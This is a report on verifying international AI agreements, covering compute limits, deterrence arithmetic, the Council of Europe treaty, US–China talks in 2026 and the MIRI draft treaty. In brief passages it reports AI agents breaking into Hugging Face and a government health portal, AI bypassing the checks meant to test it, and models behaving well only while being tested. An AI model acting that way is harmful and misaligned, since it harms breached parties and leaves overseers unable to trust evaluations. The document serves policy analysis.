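# Verifiable International Agreements on AI and the Public's Right to Know About AI Development

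## What do a verifiable agreement and a right to know mean for AI?

A verifiable international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) limits how states develop or use AI systems and gives each state a way to judge whether the others are keeping the limits. The public's right to know is the claim that people exposed to the risks of AI development are morally or legally entitled to information about it. Both concern much the same facts, such as what a developer is training, on how many chips, and what its safety tests found. They differ in who receives those facts and whether anyone checks them.

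The AI models discussed here consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Training is the computation that adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so developers guard them closely. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general models.

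Compute means the chips that training and inference require, and the work done on them. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all draw on the same chips, so compute used for one is not available for the others. This helps an inspector, because if a data centre's chips were busy serving customers all month, they were not also training a forbidden model.

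A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is the unit of computing work and is roughly one addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though chips in real runs perform fewer operations than this. A thousand H100s would reach the same total in 1,000 days, so a limit on total FLOP is different from a limit on speed.

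### Treaties, declarations and company promises

A state's commitment to a limit can be more or less binding. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "memorandum of understanding" can be as binding as a "convention". Even an oral agreement can be as binding if the parties intend it to be, according to a glossary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

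In a political declaration, governments state what they will do without becoming legally bound to do it. Most of what the United States and China have recently said to each other about AI looks like this. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His account, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention a written text or a legal obligation.

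A voluntary company commitment is weaker still, since no state is a party and the company can usually revise it alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists cases in which leading AI companies invested less in safety than they had promised, or published safety frameworks that contained no commitments.

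How binding a promise is doesn't determine how well anyone can check it. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty that dates from 1975, yet an effort to add a compliance protocol was still under way when Roberts (2001) wrote *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Two governments could also give inspectors access under an arrangement that no court could enforce.

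### The rule, the check and the response

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. Verification is this checking, by which one party judges whether another is keeping the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that verification usually works by trying to detect violations, and contrasts it with relying on goodwill.

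Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than some number of FLOP. Each declares its data centres and the work they did. The party being checked is called the prover. The verifier, which might be the other government or an international body, tests the declarations and looks for undeclared computing work. The agreement can treat a prover's refusal to allow a test as a breach in itself, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice already treats such refusals as a sign of something worse. Responding to a violation normally falls to someone other than the verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, verifies nuclear agreements but refers apparent violations to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

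Each part can fail while the others work. As far as outsiders can tell, the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI sets a rule but provides no way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. A rule can also be verifiable but badly chosen. An inspector might prove that a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit, but as Baker and colleagues concede, somebody would still have to show that models below that limit are safe.

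### Why chips make AI checkable at all

Software is hard to inspect because it copies instantly and leaves little trace, so the case for verification rests on the hardware it runs on. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, at a cost Baker and colleagues put on the scale of billions of dollars. By early 2025, the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. Electricity and algorithms matter too, but they have far wider uses, so counting them is less informative about AI.

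The chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain in which the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors watching a handful of factories could in principle count new AI chips as they were made. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

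The argument that checking is possible in principle has weak points. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Developers might split one large training run across many small clusters. And if a dangerous model comes to need fewer chips, there will be more places to watch and more people able to break the rule.

Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, where they expected severe political obstacles. If they are right, military decisions, on which Washington and Beijing have announced an understanding, may be among the harder subjects to verify. Scher and Thiergart thought many agreements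 could be verified even at short notice, but only if governments accepted intrusive physical inspection, because most of the technical methods still needed years of research.

### When does checking deter cheating?

Rivals want verification because restraint by only one side can leave that side worse off. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, if carelessly built, could escape control or help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes care while its rival does not weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from the rival's system.

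Gan describes the dilemma with illustrative payoffs. If both powers pause, each gets 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1.0. A power that advances secretly while the other waits gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Both would rather pause than race together. But each does better by advancing whatever the other does (3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses, 1.0 rather than 0.6 if it advances), so without monitoring both race. Each will hold back only if it expects to catch the other cheating.

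How good must the checking be? Take compliance as the baseline, worth zero. Let undetected cheating gain the cheater G, let detected cheating cost it L, and let p be the chance of detection. The cheater's average result is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero. Rearranging gives G < p × (G + L), and so

p > G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition, in different letters, from a general model of arms-control verification.

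If the gain from getting away with a violation equals the loss from getting caught (G = L), the threshold is 50%, so an inspector who would catch slightly more than half of all violations deters them. If the gain is nine times the loss (G = 9L), the threshold is 90%. Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, multiplying the penalty by nine would bring it back down to 50%. A state that fears its rival would win lasting dominance through AI is in effect assuming that G is enormous, and it will demand either near-certain detection or a far heavier penalty.

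Gan's payoffs give a gain of 0.7 (3.2 minus 2.5) and a loss of 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0), so the threshold is about 32%. At that threshold, a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Deterrence works on a government that calculates that cheating isn't worth the risk. It offers much less protection against one that misjudges the odds, or that values winning more than its rival supposed. Gan says that no evidence guides two of the main values behind these payoffs, so the 32% illustrates the reasoning and should not serve as a target for inspectors.

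The loss L deserves as much attention as the detection rate. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gain. In a follow-up article that Roberts discusses, he considered a victim that only restores the military situation that existed before the agreement. The cheater may then conclude that it has nothing to lose, which means L is zero in the formula and no detection rate short of certainty is enough to deter it. Gan's model avoids this problem because a return to racing is worth 1.5 less than continued cooperation, so it is itself a punishment. Whether a return to racing would punish a real government depends on how much that government values the agreement, and one that signed reluctantly may not value it much.

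False accusations have the opposite effect because they harm states that comply, which shrinks the advantage of complying. In Avenhaus's version of the condition, if inspectors wrongly accuse an innocent state one time in ten, and this harms it half as much as a true finding would, the threshold in the equal case rises from 50% to 52.5%.

Inspectors must also detect a violation before the violator benefits from it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest tolerable delay the "critical time". In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of a mutual pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating two years in needs only 5.74 months. The same monitoring that has a 32% chance of finding the violation within 12 months has only about a 17% chance within 5.74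 months, so the agreement no longer deters cheating.

None of this requires certainty, which no arms-control agreement has offered. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggested asking whether detection stays ahead of concealment, whether the treaty meets a state's needs given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation, and whether remedies could reverse the damage in time. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification warns that arguments about how much checking is enough often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable, and this warning applies to AI as well.

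### Telling a rival and telling the public

Disclosure means that a developer or government gives out information about its AI work, and verification means that somebody checks such information. Information can be disclosed without being checked, and somebody can check it without making the result public.

A state could let foreign inspectors, including those from a rival government, confirm the size of its training runs without telling its own citizens anything. Much of the research on verification aims at roughly this arrangement, because states and companies will not open their data centres if doing so exposes model weights or trade secrets. The methods that Baker and colleagues favour would let a verifier test a claim without taking away the underlying data, and even their whistleblower programmes would send reports to a verifier, not the press.

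In the more familiar opposite case, a company publishes a report saying that its model passed certain safety tests, and everyone can read it, but no outsider has confirmed it. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing the company's public product is not enough to confirm such claims. The tests reveal nothing about systems that the company or a government runs privately, such as one built for cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. A model's answers are also poor evidence of how its developer trained it.

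A verifiable agreement and a right to know can also be combined. One rule on Baker and colleagues' list would require developers to publish the existence of every frontier model, the compute used to train it or the results of its safety tests, and a verifier would then confirm that the disclosures were true and complete. Rivals can also use public information to check whether others are complying with an agreement. For example, the research group Epoch AI, whose work Koopmanschap and Barten draw on, used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate many large AI data centres.

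The understanding on military AI shows that a public statement may reveal little about whether an agreement can be verified. The American public heard about it when Bessent described it to CNBC, and Udinmwen found no explanation from either side of how it would work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments have no way of checking each other or have agreed on one without disclosing it.

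## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and is any of it checked?

Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI, set up two United Nations bodies and issued a series of summit declarations. In 2026 the United States and China opened a dialogue. None of this lets one state inspect another's AI work. The treaty comes closest, because its parties must report to each other on how they apply it, but each party writes its own report and the treaty does not cover national defence.

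### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first ten signatories, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by its terms. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it by early 2025.

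A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For all other companies, the state can either apply the same obligations or address the risks through measures it chooses. It must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The treaty itself bans nothing and sets no limits on compute or model capabilities.

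The treaty's exemptions cover most of what worries rival powers. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In most cases, the treaty would therefore not apply to a government that trains a powerful model for its intelligence services, or to a company that trains one and keeps it in-house.

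States that have ratified the treaty meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties to follow up on it. Each state reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. States must also maintain their own oversight bodies. There are no international inspectors, and parties that disagree about compliance are expected to negotiate. These arrangements may be adequate for a human-rights treaty. Citizens, courts and journalists can often see a breach of such a treaty for themselves, but they are much less likely to see a secret training run.

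The EU's AI Act has stronger enforcement, but it is legislation that binds companies and is not a bargain between rival states.

### The UN bodies and the AI summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, and the General Assembly asked it not to prescribe policy. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose limits on states or demand records from developers.

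In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel said that the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Such a blunt judgement may help governments agree on what the dangers are. But the panel has no right of access to the systems that companies and militaries keep private, and an agreement between rivals would have to cover those systems.

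At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but accepted no limits. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, but compliance was left to the companies.

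Agreement narrowed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the declaration but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growingategory of industry, while the British government said the declaration did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address national security. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The summit declarations are political statements, and no one is responsible for checking whether the signatories act on them.

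### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks then lapsed and resumed in May 2026, the month Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

Trade officials took the next step. In September, according to The Tribune's column, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for about eight hours and discussed how each side might notify the other of AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of the two countries' consultations on economic and trade issues.

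Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The statements announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council kept the term "AI" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Each statement covers the incident channel in a single sentence, without defining an incident.

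On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was not yet working. *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), from the US government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, relays a Reuters report that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

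Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent described the understanding on military AI to CNBC the next day, but VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it.

The Chinese account is more general. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but named no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a similar account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together on these aims. An appeal to work together is weaker than an agreed rule. Beijing may well accept Bessent's version, but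 it could also deny making any specific promise without contradicting its own published account.

Bessent's version is unclear. The Straits Times reported him saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered an attack and the drones chose their own targets, the second wording would permit it, because a human launched the operation. The first seems to forbid it, because the drones made military decisions with no human taking part. Centrum.cz raises a similar question about whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm every strike. An inspector would need the answer before examining any weapon.

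In a narrower precedent, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording covers much more, including operations that armies have strong reasons to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. He agreed that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be formally involved but contribute very little.

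On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, says that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. It counts the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round. The article was published before the planned meeting, so it is not evidence of a result. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have been the promised round, because a 24 November caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a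 commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why an incident channel needs a definition

People often compare the planned channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. According to the Tribune's column, the comparison is only partly right, because both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear incident looked like, while no shared definition of an AI incident exists. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, lists some events that could count as one in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*: a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

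Experts who spoke to VOA described the relevant incidents differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

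Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the same thing happened to a Chinese portal, Triolo's trigger would oblige Washington to call Beijing. Chan's might not, unless the breach did serious damage. Without a call, Beijing might discover the breach itself, trace it to an American company and wonder why nobody had warned it.

A low threshold also has drawbacks. A rival would learn something from every alert about what a model can do or where its developer lost control, and a large number of minor alerts could make the important one easy to miss. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. With a high threshold, the governments would exchange fewer secrets, but each would have to guess about everything below it.

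Setting the threshold would not be enough. Triolo pointed out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Someone with technical training must then promptly judge whether the incident crosses the threshold. Sisson added that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons, so the channel also needs a way to get warnings from engineers to the presidents.

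Even a prompt warning may not be believed. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and found it unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking. A government planning an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. The channel gives the recipient no way to check the message. That would require evidence, such as records of what the agents did and what instructions they had.

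An agreed threshold for reporting incidents would still make one promise partly checkable. At present, neither government breaks a rule by staying silent about an incident. If both had agreed to report every unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent, and the victim or a journalist later exposed one, this would show that the other government had either failed to report it or failed to learn of it. In the Australian case, it was the victim's government that spoke about the intrusion. This check would not catch incidents that stay inside a laboratory and harm no outsider.

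### Calls for something stronger

A few days before Xi's visit, political leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. According to the Tribune's column, the first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories pointed to cases in which AI had bypassed the checks meant to test it, including the Hugging Face incident.

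Their proposals go further than anything Washington and Beijing have announced. Companies would publish their safety protocols and submit to mandatory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The leaders also want the UN to consider creating a body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The column compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

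The United States and China did not sign the Call, and neither did the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea or India. The signatories together are a large market, and they can regulate companies that sell to their citizens. But a UN body with no access to American or Chinese data centres could verify little about frontier training. The Call is also only a political statement. Its signatories agreed that such a body should be considered, but they have not accepted inspection.

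Leading figures from all the major AI developers have also asked for verification. Their letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support work on tools that would help humanity deliberately pace automated AI development. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, such tools might have to prove that certain chips are running finished models and not training new ones, or that a model doing AI research inside a company is the same one that passed agreed safety tests. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the demand. It concedes that developers of these tools still need companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

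The letter shows that people at rival companies want the option of a coordinated slowdown. It does not commit any of them to slow down, and the request went to only one of the two governments that would have to agree.

### What the governments want, and why

Trump's statements on AI regulation are hard to reconcile. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" because rules could destroy the technology's potential. He also said that AI had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but two months later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

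Bessent's argument is more consistent. He thinks the two countries should cooperate to avoid misunderstandings, but he also thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks, is for American laboratories to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. At home the administration relies on the voluntary White House Accord, whose six signatory companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

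In mid-November the United States and nine other countries also signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, under the US-led Pax Silica initiative. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Export controls and supply-chain pacts limit what a rival can build and don't require the rival's consent, so they appeal to a government that believes it is ahead. But they give China no assurance about what the United States is building.

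China says the UN should have the central role. On 28 September its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance and said China was ready to continue its dialogue with the United States, because both would help AI benefit people widely, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the Pax Silica declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作* reports that China and the Netherlands supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN in a November statement. The statement also stressed the importance of talks on export controls. US restrictions keep the newest chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML out of China.

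China's preference for the UN therefore also serves its own interest, since a forum in which every state has a voice would give it more influence than one run by Washington and its allies. A harsher view, in the Tribune's column, is that Beijing is content with high-minded language while conceding nothing on capability. That view has some support. China did not sign the Call for Control, which proposed exactly the kind of UN role that China says it favours but would also have exposed Chinese developers to outside verification.

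The middle powers, meaning influential states that do not lead in AI, do not share one position. Those that signed the Call want rules that include them, because they bear the risks of models built elsewhere. India has argued that governance must not make the capability gap between the leaders and everyone else permanent. The Call's signatories echoed that concern, but India did not sign, apparently to keep its options open. It has also stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization that China promotes. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India signed the declaration for Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain pact, but not the Call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both, so joining the pact evidently does not stop a government from asking for a verification body that Washington has not endorsed.

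Few specialists expect the two leading powers to go much further soon. Chan told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. He still saw the dialogue as useful for building confidence.

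| Instrument | Legally binding? | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | States report on themselves to a Conference of the Parties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | None; they set no limits on states |
| AI summit declarations | No | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No formal agreement | None; each side would report its own incidents |
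| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | No published text | None announced |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | No | None yet; asks the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No; a request to the US government | None; asks for support to develop the tools |

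## What could a verifiable agreement require?

Proposals for stronger agreements range from a duty to report accidents to a worldwide halt on training more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty at the demanding end of this range, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with human extinction from AI. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, a deal that would let development continue while the United States and China monitor each other's data centres.

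States are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Strict rules can be easier to check than mild ones. An inspector could probably check a ban on large training runs with more confidence than a promise to test models carefully, even though the ban is far more demanding.

### Notices, tests and red lines

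An agreement could require governments to notify each other of AI incidents without restricting what developers do. A verifier could compare the notices with incidents that victims had made public. It would need developers' internal logs to find incidents that had no effect outside the laboratory, and few governments would open those logs for such a modest rule.

States could also share information before anything goes wrong. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The guidelines would not need to be verified, but if the two governments also exchanged facts, such as how many chips each had, each would need evidence from the other's data centres or from its own intelligence services to judge whether the figures were complete.

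A more demanding agreement would require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The verifier would have to establish that the developer ran the agreed tests, that the results met the agreed standard, and that the developer released the same weights it had tested. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compliance with safety evaluations among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Inspectors could plausibly confirm that a test took place, but experts would have to judge whether it was good enough, and experts from rival states may not agree.

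A rule that required tests only at public release would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in. Governments could require tests before a company uses a model internally, but the verifier would then need to know about every model the company has, including those it never announces.

A red line is a complete ban on a particular use or ability of AI. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons is a red line on a use. To verify it, an inspector would have to see how a rival's nuclear command makes decisions, which is among the things a military is least likely to reveal. A demonstration wouldn't prove lasting compliance, since the military could change its software or procedures the next day.

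Verifying a ban on an ability requires access to the model itself. If states forbade any model that could design a biological weapon, the verifier would need to examine every capable model with a test that reliably brings out the ability if it is there. When testers fail to bring it out, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right approach.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a much broader red line. It would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. To enforce this ban, inspectors would need a sign they can measure before a superintelligence appears, because by then the harm the signatories fear might already have begun. Scher and colleagues say their draft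 describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

### Counting operations instead of judging models

The earlier sign they chose is the amount of computation used in training. To measure it, inspectors must first know where the chips are. A registration rule would require states to declare who holds more than a certain number of AI chips, and where. The verifier would compare these declarations with factory output, sales records and the chips it finds on site. The United Nations brief argues that this is feasible because computing hardware has measurable properties, such as operations per second and memory, and because only a few companies have enough of it to matter. A register doesn't restrain anyone by itself, because it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

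A cap on training forbids any run above a certain number of FLOP. Inspectors can check compliance using a physical limit: a data centre cannot have done more operations than its number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. A site with 1,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can do at most about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. If inspectors know that the chips arrived ten days ago, they know, without reading any code or testing any model, that nobody has used them to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. Once the chips have been there long enough to reach that total, inspectors need further evidence, such as proof that the chips spent most of their time serving customers.

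Inspectors have no comparable calculation for a rule against dangerous models. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Inspectors could test a model only once it was at least partly trained, and by then somebody might have copied the weights. With a FLOP limit, they can see a run approaching the limit and stop it. Disputes over a FLOP limit would also be about a number, while disputes over danger would depend on the judgement of experts whose governments have a stake in the answer.

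The cap is easier to check because it limits the computation used in training rather than how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous model. Developers can also get better results from the same amount of training by improving their algorithms or by using more computation each time they run the finished model. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in the computation used to run models could undermine rules based on training. A state could therefore obey the cap while its models became more dangerous.

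Governments could limit the share of compute that goes to research instead of capping individual runs. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, give the example of a company that must use 80% of its compute to serve customers and may use 20% for research and development. The verifier would have to tell these uses apart. It would need to know whose requests the chips were answering, as well as whether they were doing training or inference, because a company's own AI agents use inference when they do research.

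A halt would ban all large new training runs. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a particular run deserved permission, because any large new run would be a violation. But they would need confidence that no such run was taking place anywhere, including at undeclared sites.

### What the MIRI draft would require

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments accept far less risk from nuclear power and other industries.

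The drafters estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership, but it gives control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council could admit other states with significant power over AI, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checking. The drafters kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They expect most other countries to join once they understand the risks, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions for those that are reluctant.

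The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Strict Threshold is low compared with the compute used to train some models that existed when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would let people keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

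To enforce these limits, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips and bring them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. They would have continuing physical access to the monitored sites, where they would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

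### Why the draft pairs a training limit with a chip limit

The 16-chip limit makes sense only alongside the FLOP limits. Take 16 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Together they perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

To reach 10^22 FLOP they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. To reach 10^24 FLOP they need a hundred times as long, which is about five years. The same calculation for larger numbers of chips gives very different results:

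| H100s running at 40% of top speed | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

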